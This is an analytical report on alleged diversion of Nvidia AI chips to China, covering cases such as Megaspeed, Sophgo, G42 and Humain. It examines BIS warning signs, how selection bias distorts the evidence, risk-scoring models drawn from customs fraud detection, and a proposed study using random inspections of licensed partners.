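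The indictment of December 8, 2026 goes much further than earlier public statements by the US government. Gulf News reports that it accuses Megaspeed of helping to divert Nvidia's chips to China while claiming to be an ordinary cloud company. It also alleges that the electronics company run by Shuwei Shao, the new defendant, is affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. The US attorney in Manhattan, quoted in the Korea Times, said Megaspeed's customers included some "with ties to the Chinese military", and Inquisitr adds that one was a conglomerate. The indictment also refers to an "Owner-1" whose description appears to match Alice Huang, but it does not name Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing.

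If prosecutors prove this, the case will support the arguments about finance and ready buyers, because Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. But it would not explain the 50,000 missing chips, because the indictment concerns servers made by Super Micro, while Epoch AI notes reports that Megaspeed's suppliers were Nvidia and a server company called Aivres. A conviction could therefore confirm that Megaspeed took part in diversion without showing what happened to most of the hardware it imported.

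Singapore's police are still trying to find out whether the servers they are investigating were sent on from Malaysia. The ministry complains that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that US authorities provided little information despite repeated requests. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's local unit shipped its chips to another country.

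### Sophgo's orders at TSMC

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, is suspected of ordering chips as its own and passing them on to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American restrictions. It found that the chip matched one it had made for Sophgo, halted shipments to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

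The physical evidence is unusually strong because investigators started with the chip in the final product and traced it back to the order. It shows where the chips went much more clearly than why. Sophgo might have designed the chip for Huawei from the start, or another company might have been an intermediary between them.

The Sophgo case is less informative about state backing. Sophgo's best-known tie is to Bitmain, a private maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines, and Huawei says its own employees own Huawei. A check of Sophgo's shareholders would not have shown Huawei as a listed owner, so the Affiliates Rule would not have applied on that basis. The relevant tie was an alleged customer relationship. TSMC could have spotted it more easily from the chip's design than from a company register, because the chip was suitable for a large AI processor of the kind Huawei sold.

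BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule for chip manufacturers that relies on this kind of technical evidence. The rule presumes that certain advanced chips need a licence unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and it introduced a vetting form and lists of approved designers. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways manufacturers can overcome that presumption for unapproved designers, according to Morrison Foerster. A manufacturer may therefore now have to treat an order as restricted even if it finds no link to Huawei.

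### G42 and Humain

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Its ties to China have included using Huawei equipment, working with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid-19 testing, and holding a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, through an investment fund. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42.

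G42 then began cutting these ties. It said it was removing Chinese hardware and had sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. This supports the argument that large partners have a lot to lose, since G42 apparently valued access to American technology more than its Chinese business. But sellers and officials can verify that shares have been sold more easily than they can verify that engineers have stopped working together.

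Humain, which Saudi Arabia launched in May 2025, has a shorter history and weaker known links. The venture capital arm of Aramco, the Saudi oil company, invested in the Chinese AI company Zhipu, which BIS later put on the Entity List. In October 2025 Aramco agreed to take a minority stake in Humain. But Zhipu owns no part of Humain and has no obvious power over it. In a database that recorded only whether a connection existed, this would look the same as a listed Chinese company owning part of the buyer.

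In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised each company to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or the equivalent, provided it met security and reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the wider agreements with the two governments provide "strong security conditions". Outsiders cannot tell from the public descriptions how often anyone will count the chips or whether the companies must report their cloud customers.

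Neither company is accused in the AI-server prosecutions or appears in Epoch AI's list of 12 alleged diversions. This is only mildly reassuring, because the first chips from the November 2025 approvals have been in place for a year at most, and complicated export cases take several years to become public. American officials have mostly objected to G42's relationships, which can be worrying even if the company never passes on a chip.

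### Chinese universities with defence ties

The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in Chinese government purchase records cost $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each. Most of the universities and research institutes that bought them have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. Suppliers included the chips in much larger contracts and delivered them through companies without the usual credentials.

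These purchases are good evidence that institutions with state and defence ties want restricted chips and can find suppliers. They are weaker evidence about the suppliers abroad, because the records start with the Chinese buyer and do not establish which foreign company, if any, first passed the chips on. A distributor in Malaysia might have known that its server was going to a defence laboratory, or it might have sold to a broker in Hong Kong without asking.

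Public institutions in China publish many of their purchases, while a private AI company can buy a thousand chips without issuing a tender. Researchers who search government records will therefore mostly find government buyers, which does not show that state-backed institutions buy more smuggled chips than private companies do.

### Licensed partners and buyers who needed no licence

Licensed partners are foreign buyers that receive goods under a licence or a standing authorisation, so officials have had a chance to examine their owners and impose conditions. Most companies that bought AI servers in Southeast Asia before November 19, 2026 did not go through such a review.

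| Company or group | Reported ties | Authorisation for the first sale | Evidence of onward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Chinese origins, disputed control, alleged military-linked affiliate | No licence known | Prosecutors' allegations, about 50,000 chips uncounted |
| Sophgo | Suspected customer relationship with Huawei | No licence known | Matching chip in a Huawei product |
| G42 | Past dealings with Huawei, BGI and ByteDance | Licensed, at least from November 2025 | No known prosecution over AI servers |
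| Humain | Indirect link to Zhipu through Aramco | Licensed | No known prosecution over AI servers |
| Chinese universities | Government and defence industry | No licence known | They are final users, and their suppliers' routes are mostly unknown |

No BIS licence is known to have covered the first sale in any of the eight AI-server prosecutions or in the Sophgo case. Epoch AI's list of 12 alleged diversions, which overlaps with those cases, does not record whether any sale had a licence. There therefore appears to be no known case of a licensed partner diverting AI chips.

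Finding no diversion among licensed partners would be encouraging if there were many of them and investigators could be sure of catching any that diverted chips. Suppose that 20 licensed partners have each held chips for two years and none has diverted any. Even with perfect detection, a true diversion rate of nearly 14% would produce that result one time in 20, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. With 200 partners, a rate of 1.5% would do the same. Both rates would be higher if investigators could miss some diversions.

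Licensing could reduce diversion by screening out bad buyers and making the others more careful. But it also changes who applies, because a company that planned to divert chips could avoid review by ordering from a country where it needed no licence. That would make licensed buyers look safe even if the review achieved little. The November 2026 rule has mostly removed that option for advanced chips in Malaysia and its neighbours, so future licensed partners may include more risky companies than past ones did.

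BIS's validated end-user program lets approved companies receive certain goods without a licence for each shipment. At the end of 2025 BIS removed three chip factories in China from the program and presented this as closing a loophole that had benefited Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories. It did not announce that any of them had diverted equipment, so researchers should not record the loss of an authorisation as a violation.

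Licences for companies on the Entity List are a separate matter, because they permit direct sales to the companies the controls target. BIS states in its annual report for fiscal 2025 that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 of these licences, most of them for SMIC and Huawei. That is about 44 a month over four years. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted only 16, or fewer than two a month, for unusual situations such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries.

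BIS uses the comparison to accuse the previous administration of "rubber-stamping" applications. The accusation would be easier to judge if BIS had also published the number of applications and refusals and the value of the goods. Companies may have stopped applying because they expected a refusal, and a licence for office equipment is very different from one for chipmaking machines.

The licences show that a listed, state-backed company could sometimes still buy American goods. SMIC had less reason to use a smuggler for anything it could buy openly. If motive matters as much as the argument about ties requires, companies with links to SMIC and Huawei should have become riskier when licences fell sharply in 2025. Nobody has published evidence on whether they did.

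### How unequal scrutiny can create a link

Investigators can make companies with ties to state-backed firms look more likely to divert goods simply by examining more of them. Suppose there are 1,000 foreign buyers with such ties and 1,000 without, and that 5% of each group divert goods. Inspectors visit 20% of the tied companies and 2% of the others, chosen at random within each group, and recognise every diverter they visit. On average, they would find 10 diverters among the tied companies and 1 among the others.

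| | Tied companies | Untied companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Diverters | 50 | 50 |
| Companies inspected | 200 | 20 |
| Diverters caught | 10 | 1 |
| Caught, as a share of all companies | 1% | 0.1% |
| Caught, as a share of inspected companies | 5% | 5% |

Inspectors catch ten tied diverters for every untied one, although ties make no difference to the risk. Anyone who read only the resulting prosecutions would conclude that ties were an excellent warning sign. The correction is straightforward if the inspection rates are known:

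ratio of diverters caught = ratio of true diversion rates × ratio of inspection rates

In the example, tied and untied companies were equally risky, but inspectors caught ten tied diverters for each untied one because they visited tied companies ten times as often. Tied companies would have been twice as risky if inspectors had caught 20 tied diverters for each untied one with the same ratio of visits, or if they had caught ten but visited tied companies only five times as often.

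Comparing failure rates among the companies that inspectors visited, as in the last row of the table, solves the problem only if inspectors choose companies in the same way within both groups. Suppose BIS routinely visits companies with Chinese owners but visits others only after a tip. Four of the 20 untied companies it visited might then turn out to be diverters, a failure rate of 20% compared with 5% for tied companies. The untied companies would look four times as risky, again with no real difference between the groups.

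Small samples make the problem worse. If 5% of partners without state ties divert goods and inspectors check 20 of them at random, there is about a 36% chance that they find no diverters. The record would then contain ten diverters with state ties and none without, which would look like overwhelming evidence that such ties predict diversion.

American investigators probably examine companies with ties to state-backed firms more often than others, although BIS has not published inspection rates by ownership. Kharon's observation that almost every recent chip-industry case involved SMIC is consistent with this. If the difference in scrutiny is large, the known cases could look much as they do now even if ties had no effect on the risk of diversion. They could also look this way if ties greatly increased the risk, because state-backed companies may be better at hiding what they do.

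Unequal scrutiny also affects which ties are discovered. Suppose 30% of buyers have a hidden Chinese investor, and the share is the same among those who divert goods and those who don't. A routine check finds one in five of these investors, while a criminal investigation finds all of them. The files would show a Chinese investor behind 30% of the diverters who were caught but only 6% of other buyers, a fivefold difference due entirely to unequal scrutiny.

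Police, journalists, a short seller and C4ADS have all studied Megaspeed's owners because the company was already under suspicion, and they found former names, an offshore company and a disputed chief executive. Some of Malaysia's other data center companies may have equally complicated histories that nobody has had a reason to trace.

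## Turning the record into a prediction

Exporters already try to predict diversion, mostly by comparing a buyer with a list of warning signs and asking more questions if something matches. For advanced chips, the main list is in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which the agency published on May 13, 2025 in response to schemes it had identified. This list supplements an older one for exports in general.

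### BIS's warning signs

The table condenses the 11 signs into nine rows. The second and third columns are rough judgements, since nobody has published measurements.

| Warning sign | Honest buyers who might show it | How hard it is to hide |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced chips before October 2022, or a significant increase since | Most companies that entered or expanded in AI | Hard |
| Home address, virtual office or shipping company given as the place of use | Some start-ups | Easy |
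| Little online presence, or suspicious differences between language versions of a website | Small firms with few customers | Easy |
| Unknown installation address, or unclear headquarters or parent company | Firms with offshore holding companies | Moderate |
| Ultimate consignee in an unrelated business, such as freight forwarding | Few | Easy |
| Address the same as or similar to a listed party's | Tenants of large office buildings | Easy |
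| Purchaser in a country to which chips need a licence | Every buyer there | Moderate |
| Data center can't affirm that it has the power, cooling or space | Firms whose buildings are behind schedule | Hard without false documents |
| Cloud company can't affirm that its users have no Chinese headquarters | Firms that sell through resellers | Easy to lie about |

The first row covers much of the AI industry. A customer matches if it received no advanced chips before October 2022, or if it received some and then bought significantly more. Only customers whose purchases stayed roughly level or fell match neither sign, and demand for AI servers has risen sharply since October 2022.

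A warning sign does not automatically make a sale illegal, but the exporter should look for an explanation. BIS recommends checking when the customer was founded, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It also recommends getting a signed end-user certificate and a written statement from the data center confirming that the user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. Ideally, the supplier or an independent auditor then visits the site. Data centers of 10 megawatts or more deserve extra scrutiny because they could be used to train large models for Chinese companies.

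Morrison Foerster advises infrastructure suppliers and data center operators to include audit rights and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks in their contracts. It tells banks to look for payments from companies not named on the shipping papers. None of BIS's 11 signs concerns payment, although money from China appears repeatedly in the AI-server cases.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule now makes some of this checking compulsory. Chip exporters, foundries and data centers must examine their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. However, Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry, so exporters may have fewer chances to learn which signs proved useful.

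Morrison Foerster notes that many of the schemes in recent cases match BIS's list of warning signs. ALX Solutions, for example, was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips the company exported. These matches don't independently test the list, because BIS based its May 2025 guidance on schemes it already knew about, and the ALX scheme allegedly began in October 2022. A fair test would use schemes that began after the guidance came out and that investigators found without using the list.

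BIS has also sent letters to more than 20 American companies naming over 600 parties in third countries that had continued to sell dual-use goods to Russia, according to the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. A record of such sales is probably a much stronger sign of diversion than a poor website, but the letters help only the companies that received them, and only until the buyer changes its name.

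### Why a common sign may predict little

The value of a warning sign depends on how often honest buyers show it and on the base rate, the share of all buyers who divert goods. Suppose 2% of 10,000 buyers divert goods, and 80% of diverters and 10% of honest buyers show the sign. It flags 160 of the 200 diverters, but also 980 of the 9,800 honest buyers. A flagged buyer then has a 14% chance (160 ÷ 1,140) of being a diverter.

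| Base rate | Diverters flagged | Honest buyers flagged | Chance that a flagged buyer diverts | Chance that an unflagged buyer diverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 16 | 998 | 1.6% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% | 2.4% |

The general formula is Bayes' rule, where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of diverters with the sign and *h* is the share of honest buyers with it:

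chance that a flagged buyer diverts = *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *h*(1 − *b*))

In this example, if 2% of buyers were diverters, a seller who refused every flagged buyer would turn away about six honest customers for each diverter. The same sign would still be good for choosing which buyers to visit. The seller would find a diverter in about one of every seven visits to flagged buyers, compared with one in 50 for buyers picked at random and about one in 220 for unflagged buyers.

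A sign that every diverter shows can be nearly useless for prediction. If all diverters and half of honest buyers first bought advanced chips after October 2022, that fact would raise the probability that a buyer is a diverter only from 2% to 3.9%. A reader of indictments would see the sign in every case and could mistake it for a strong warning.

None of the three inputs is known for AI chips. The 80% is the easiest to guess from public records, but those records cover only diverters who were caught, and careful diverters may show the sign less often. The 2% is also a guess, because BIS's inspection results cover only the buyers it chose to visit. Exporters could measure the 10% fairly well by counting how many of their established customers show each sign. A few undetected diverters among those customers would barely change the result.

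Combining signs can help, but only if they provide separate information. In the example, the sign is eight times as common among diverters as among honest buyers. If two such signs occurred independently within each group, seeing both would multiply the odds of diversion by 64, raising the probability from 2% to 57%. But many of the real signs overlap. A company founded after October 2022 cannot have received chips before then, so a checklist that gives one point for the founding date and another for the lack of earlier chip shipments counts the same fact twice.

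### Fitting a risk score

A risk score combines many features with weights estimated from past sales. Each row of the data would describe one sale to a foreign buyer, using only facts available on the day of the sale. For a sale to Megaspeed in December 2023, the row could include the company's recent change of shareholders but not what Singapore's police learned in 2025 about Alice Huang's role.

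The outcome would be 1 if the buyer unlawfully passed the goods on within, say, 24 months, 0 if someone had established that it did not, and blank if nobody had checked.

A simple way to estimate the weights is logistic regression, which expresses the risk as the logarithm of the odds. In the example with a 2% base rate, the fitted equation would be:

log odds of diversion = −5.40 + 3.58 × sign

The equation gives a probability of about 14% when the sign is present (coded as 1) and about 0.5% when it is absent (coded as 0). A real score would add a term for each additional feature, and a computer would calculate the weights that made the recorded outcomes most likely.

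Researchers often collect equal numbers of guilty and innocent cases because guilty ones are rare. Suppose a sample contains 100 diverters and 100 honest buyers, and the sign appears in 80 of the diverters and 10 of the honest buyers. A model fitted to this sample would give a flagged buyer an 89% chance of diverting. If the true base rate was 2%, the model would still rank buyers correctly, but the probability would be far too high. The modeller would have to correct the constant in the equation, which again requires a base rate.

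A modeller should test the score on later sales than those used to fit it. For example, the modeller might fit it to sales made through 2023 and test it on sales made in 2024, keeping all of a buyer's sales in the same group. If the modeller split the sales at random instead, a scheme discovered in 2024 could help the score "predict" a similar one from 2023.

Overall accuracy is a bad measure of a model's performance. If 2% of buyers divert goods, a model that labels every buyer honest is 98% accurate. More useful measures are precision, the share of flagged buyers who divert goods, and recall, the share of diverters whom the model flags. An official who relies on the model's probabilities also needs them to be calibrated, so that about one in ten buyers given a 10% probability diverts goods.

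The main obstacle is that there are few known cases. The AI-server prosecutions provide perhaps two clear examples of a foreign recipient that passed servers on. A model with ten features could fit two examples perfectly and still be useless for prediction. Older cases about Russia would add examples, but a transistor distributor may behave quite differently from a data center company. For now, experts would probably do better to set a few weights by hand, write them down and test them on later cases.

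### Buyers whom nobody checked

Most rows in such a dataset would have a blank outcome, and the blanks would not be random. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. Insurers have the same problem because they confirm fraud only in the claims they investigate.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims its model rates most likely to be fraudulent, then updates the model with the results. They found that the insurer's estimates might never settle on the true values, however many claims it investigated.

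The same could happen with chips. Suppose an inspection office believes that 5% of cloud companies and 1% of electronics distributors divert them, when the true figures are 5% and 8%. If it visits only cloud companies because they look riskier, it will confirm its estimate for them every year and never discover its mistake about distributors.

Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted risk. If the office had equal numbers of both kinds of company, it would make a sixth of its visits to distributors under this method. In 300 visits, it would inspect about 50 distributors and find about four diverters among them, whereas its model had predicted at most one.

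They also prove that the usual formulas for updating a model remain valid if the choice of claims depends only on earlier recorded results. The proof assumes that whether a claim is fraudulent depends on its recorded characteristics and not on past claims. BIS's checks would probably not qualify, because its specialists also used intelligence reports and did not record the analysis behind their choices. A buyer they found through a tip was probably riskier than its recorded features suggested.

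Evidence from other fields is less favourable to random choice. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), a research agenda, cites work on credit card data in which investigating the most suspicious transactions improved the model most. This can happen when fraud is so rare that almost all other transactions are honest and reveal little. The right mix of random and targeted checks probably depends on how rare diversion is and how quickly diverters change their methods.

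Another approach is to learn from known diverters and treat everyone else as unlabelled instead of honest. An ordinary model that compares known diverters with all other buyers predicts who gets caught. If every diverter is equally likely to be caught, a simple correction is enough:

chance that a buyer diverts = chance that it becomes a known diverter ÷ detection rate

With a detection rate of 25%, a 1% chance of becoming a known diverter means a 4% chance of diverting.

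The correction fails if some diverters are easier to catch than others. Suppose investigators catch 40% of diverters who have an American accomplice and 5% of those who act alone. If a buyer with an accomplice has a 2% chance of becoming a known diverter and a buyer acting alone has a 0.5% chance, their chances of diverting are 5% and 10%. The model therefore ranks the first buyer as riskier, although the second is twice as likely to divert. Investigators pay more attention to companies with state ties, which could cause the same error.

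Links between buyers can also help when few outcomes are known. *GraphFC* (2023) presents a model for customs offices that connects transactions in a network and is designed for use when officials have inspected only a small share of them. A similar network of chip buyers could connect companies that share a director, an address or a forwarder, so that a proven diversion by one company would raise the scores of the companies linked to it. But some of those companies would be innocent clients of the same company-formation agent.

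### How diverters respond to a published sign

Diverters can read BIS's guidance as easily as exporters can. Suppose most diverters learn to hide the sign in the example, so that 20% of them show it instead of 80%. Honest buyers have no reason to change, and 10% still show it. At a base rate of 2%, the chance that a flagged buyer diverts falls from 14% to 3.9%, while the chance for an unflagged buyer rises from 0.5% to 1.8%. A seller who kept using the old score would overestimate the risk from flagged buyers and underestimate it from unflagged ones.

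The AI-server cases involve many alleged disguises, such as relabelled chips, fake contracts and false leases. Most of these schemes began before May 2025, so they are better evidence that diverters anticipate ordinary checks than that diverters responded to BIS's list.

Signs that are expensive to fake should stay useful for prediction the longest. A diverter can buy a website or an older company cheaply. Providing several megawatts of power costs far more, and a company that has paid for it has more reason to keep the servers. But documents can be faked, so the power supply is a useful sign only if someone visits the site.

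Patterns can also change without any attempt at disguise. Smugglers may now avoid the five countries covered by the November 2026 licence requirement, but a model trained on earlier sales would still direct attention to Malaysia.

BIS could keep a risk score secret to slow this adaptation, but then sellers, who make most of the decisions about buyers who need no licence, couldn't use it. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the signs that are hard to fake and keep the others secret for choosing inspections.

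### What customs models have achieved

Customs services have gone much further than export-control agencies in using machine learning to choose inspections. They use it to detect false declarations, especially undervaluation to avoid duty.

One of them, DATE, ranks imports by their likelihood of fraud and the extra revenue an inspection would bring. Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* reports that a 2020 pilot at two Nigerian ports found fraud about 40 times more efficiently than full inspection. If "efficiently" means frauds found per inspection, the claim can be true only if at most 2.5% of goods were fraudulent, since 40 times any higher rate exceeds 100%. The figure may instead measure revenue or labour, so it is hard to compare with other results.

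DATE's developers were more cautious about its performance over time. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) report finding during the live pilot that changes in trade could be "fatal to the model performance". Most customs offices inspect only about 1% to 5% of imports, so if a model always selects shipments that resemble known frauds, inspectors have little chance of finding new kinds.

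They therefore tested a hybrid that uses most inspections on the most suspicious goods and reserves some for goods whose predictions are uncertain. It measures uncertainty as 1 − 1.8 × |*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the predicted chance of fraud. This equals 1 when *p* is 50% and falls to 0.1 when *p* is 0% or 100%. The hybrid also avoids picking many similar items. In simulations with several years of data from three African countries, it earned less at first but eventually outperformed the version that inspected only the most suspicious goods.

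Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, studied how many inspections to reserve. They used 8.4 million import records from four African countries that had inspected nearly everything by hand, so the data included outcomes even for goods that a model would not have selected. The researchers could hide the outcomes, let a model choose which goods to inspect, reveal the results for only those goods and measure what it had missed.

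The ADAPT method chooses what share of inspections should be exploratory, from 21 options ranging from none to all. It considers larger shares when new imports differ more from those of the previous four weeks, and it favours shares that have worked well before. Each country needed a different amount of exploration, and ADAPT gradually found a suitable level.

The scores in this study should be read carefully because Mai and colleagues divide precision, the share of inspections that find fraud, by the highest value possible. If 1.7% of goods are fraudulent and officers inspect 10%, even a perfect model would find fraud in only 17% of inspections, but it would score 100%. The last column applies the same calculation to each country.

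| Country | Imports | Fraud rate | Share inspected in the test | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 2% | 80% |
| C | 1.90 million | 1.7% | 10% | 17% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 10% | 41% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 10% | 82% |

These results are good evidence that exploration can be worthwhile over several years, but they do not transfer directly to diversion. The four datasets contain about 460,000 fraudulent items, while known diversions of AI chips number in the dozens at most. A customs officer also learns whether an item is fraudulent by opening the box, but a check on servers at delivery can miss diversion because a buyer who is honest that day may sell them a year later.

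Customs services are still adopting such systems. Kim (2025), a Korean journalist, reported that South Korea's customs service planned to use AI to score the risk of express cargo and international mail from January 2026.

### Detecting goods rerouted to avoid duties

Avoiding anti-dumping duties resembles diversion more than undervaluation does, because it can involve sending goods through a third country. Governments impose these duties on imports they judge unfairly cheap. If the EU taxes a Chinese product, an exporter might send it through Malaysia and declare it as Malaysian.

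*Detecting Anti-dumping Circumvention* (Barbaglia, Croux and Wilms, 2022) looked for this in monthly trade data from 2010 to 2015. For each product, it added up exports from the taxed country to every third country and from those countries to the EU. It then tested whether this total changed while the duty was in force, compared with the totals for more than 120 untaxed products.

The total is a crude measure of rerouting. If China sells Malaysia $100 million of a product and Malaysia sells the EU $10 million, at most $10 million could have passed from China through Malaysia to the EU, but the index counts $110 million. Growth in China's ordinary sales to Malaysia would therefore look like rerouting.

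Barbaglia and colleagues studied 18 trade flows, 14 of which the EU had investigated for circumvention. The better of two versions of their method flagged 12 of those 14 (86%, the figure in the paper's abstract), along with two of the four flows that the EU had not investigated. It therefore classified 14 of the 18 flows correctly, the same number as if it had flagged every flow.

An investigation also doesn't prove circumvention, and the EU may have overlooked some real cases. The 50% false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on only four uninvestigated flows. If that rate were correct, and the method worked equally well where only 2% of flows involved rerouting, a flagged flow would have a 3.4% chance of involving rerouting.

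### The lack of a tested model for diversion

No one appears to have tested a public model of export-control diversion against confirmed outcomes. Intelligence agencies and companies that sell screening services may have private models, but outsiders can't judge them. Recent research on illegal trade mostly concerns other goods and often lacks confirmed cases.

Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data*, reports some of the highest scores. The model searches trade data for plastics whose recorded volume rises as their price falls, which may indicate that traders are passing off contaminated scrap as something more valuable. It identifies "high-risk segments" with 93.75% accuracy, 89% precision and 92% recall. These segments are patterns in trade data, so the precision figure doesn't measure how many flagged shipments inspectors found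 to be mislabelled.

A second study by the same researcher, *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025), prioritized 1,288 of 100,000 trade records, mainly because of unusual prices per kilogram. A further analysis found that vague descriptions and high values were the strongest predictors of the risk score that the method itself had assigned. This finding explains how the score works but doesn't show whether the shipments were illegal.

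In *Censored Regression for Modelling International Small Arms Trading*, Lebacher, Thurner and Kauermann (2019) address a similar problem but make more modest claims. They estimate which pairs of countries probably traded small arms without reporting it, and they test the method on simulated data. They say their results point to potential underreporting but do not prove it.

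## The data that would test the link between ties and diversion

A fairly ordinary study could show whether ties to state-backed firms raise the risk of diversion by following licensed partners with such ties and similar partners without them, and comparing how many in each group passed goods on unlawfully. US agencies and chip companies already hold most of the necessary records, but these are scattered, and the way BIS chooses its inspections does not allow a fair comparison.

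### The design of the study

Each row of the data would describe one partner in one year. A data center company that received its licence in January 2025 would have one row for 2025 and another for 2026, so the study would account for how long each partner had held its goods.

The researcher would record the ties that existed on the date of the licence. They would leave out ties discovered later, because investigators look hardest into the owners of companies they already suspect. A partner that dropped a tie after getting its licence would still count as tied until its next licence.

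The researcher also has to choose a main definition of a tie before seeing any results. One reasonable definition would be that a Chinese state-backed firm owns at least 10% of the partner, directly or through other companies. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but setting it in advance prevents the researcher from trying several and picking whichever gives the largest difference between partners with and without ties. The researcher would record loans, shared directors and large customers in separate columns. The people looking up ties should search equally hard for every partner and should not know which ones failed an inspection.

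The outcome is whether the partner unlawfully transferred any of the goods that year, coded as yes, no or unknown. A "no" requires someone to have accounted for the goods after the year ended, ideally by serial number.

The comparison group would be licensed partners without ties. A researcher could match each tied partner with an untied one that is similar in other ways, or adjust statistically for other differences between the two groups.

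| Factor to hold equal | How it could create a false link |
|---|---|
| Country | Tied partners may be concentrated in countries with easy routes to China |
| Type of goods | AI chips are more profitable to resell than industrial pumps |
| Value of purchases | Large buyers have more to divert |
| Type of business | Distributors already have resale customers, while data centers mostly use what they buy |
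| Age of the company | Tied partners may be newer, and new companies may behave differently |
| Calendar year | Rules and resale prices change |

Licence conditions are harder to account for, because BIS may impose stricter ones on tied partners. If tied and untied partners then diverted goods equally often, either the ties were harmless or the conditions worked. The researcher should therefore make two comparisons. Comparing all partners, whatever their conditions, shows how tied partners behave under current supervision, which a licensing officer needs to know. Comparing only partners with similar conditions comes closer to the effect of the ties.

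The study also can't follow applicants whom BIS refused, since they never received the goods. Suppose 100 companies with ties apply and 20 of them would divert. BIS refuses 50, including 15 of the 20, which leaves 5 diverters among 50 partners, or 10%. If 10 of 100 applicants without ties would divert and BIS approves them all, their rate is also 10%. The study would correctly find no difference between licensed partners, even though applicants with ties were twice as likely to divert. Ties could therefore be a good reason to examine an application closely but be of little use in predicting which approved companies will divert.

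### Who holds the records

| Record | What it would provide | Holder | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications and conditions | The list of partners and the terms they accepted | BIS | Confidential by law |
| Shipment filings | What each partner received, and when | Census Bureau and US customs | Confidential, and they stop at the first foreign recipient |
| Inspection ratings | Whether the partner still had the goods | BIS | Incomplete, and based on targeted visits |
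| Ownership registers | Ties on the licence date | Governments where the owners are registered | Some jurisdictions keep owners secret |
| Serial numbers | Which machine went to which partner | Chipmakers, server builders and distributors | Commercially sensitive, and split among several companies |
| Location reports | Where the chips are now | Nvidia and its customers | They cover only some chips |

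Even BIS would find it hard to combine its own records. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the bureau's inspection database, which was designed to track leads and cases, cannot merge data from several sources. The study team would have to match the files in another system, allowing for misspelled names and changes of address.

A partner that lawfully resells a server abroad may leave no record in the United States. Grunewald and Fist proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, reexports and changes of ownership for controlled AI chips. Smugglers would not file these notices, but inspectors would know how many machines a partner should have. A partner with 200 servers on record and 140 in the building would have to explain the difference.

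### The confidentiality of licence information

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence information from the public. Congressional committees can obtain it but may not disclose it unless the full committee decides that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest", according to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025).

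The policy is much older than the Act. The D.C. Circuit's 2003 appeals ruling in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* quotes a similar clause from the earlier Export Administration Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce release licence information only in the national interest. The Commerce Department has argued that even the names of licence holders could reveal valuable information to competitors. This concern is reasonable for a company that has just found a new customer, but weaker for totals covering hundreds of partners.

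A law signed in August 2025 requires BIS to send two congressional committees a yearly report on licence applications and end-use checks. For each application, the report must list the applicant, the item and its classification, the end user and its location, the value, the date and the decision. It must also include the date, place and result of any end-use check. These are many of the fields the study would need. The date of the check would be especially useful, since GAO found that BIS's database did not record it.

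The law covers only buyers that are on the Entity List or the military end-user list and are in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Malaysian distributor partly owned by a Chinese state fund would not appear in the report, and neither would G42 or Humain. Akin also notes that only the aggregate statistics are public, and that senior committee members could already request the same information. The law therefore makes reporting routine but gives Congress no new access. Extending it to every licensed partner outside the United States would give the committees most of the study's data.

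Government auditors could probably do the study sooner than academics. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the older law's confidentiality clause was not meant to stop Commerce from sharing information with other federal agencies. That opinion does not settle the meaning of the 2018 Act, but GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general have already analysed BIS's inspection files and published totals from them. Either could compare partners with and without ties and publish only the group results.

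### Random inspections

BIS mostly did not record why it chose the companies it visited, so better access to existing records would not fix the ratings. If BIS chose some partners at random from a complete list, the share of them that failed would estimate the failure rate for the whole list. Choosing at random within each group would allow a fair comparison of tied and untied partners, even if BIS visited the tied ones ten times as often. Even a small number of random checks would also show how much better the specialists' choices are than chance.

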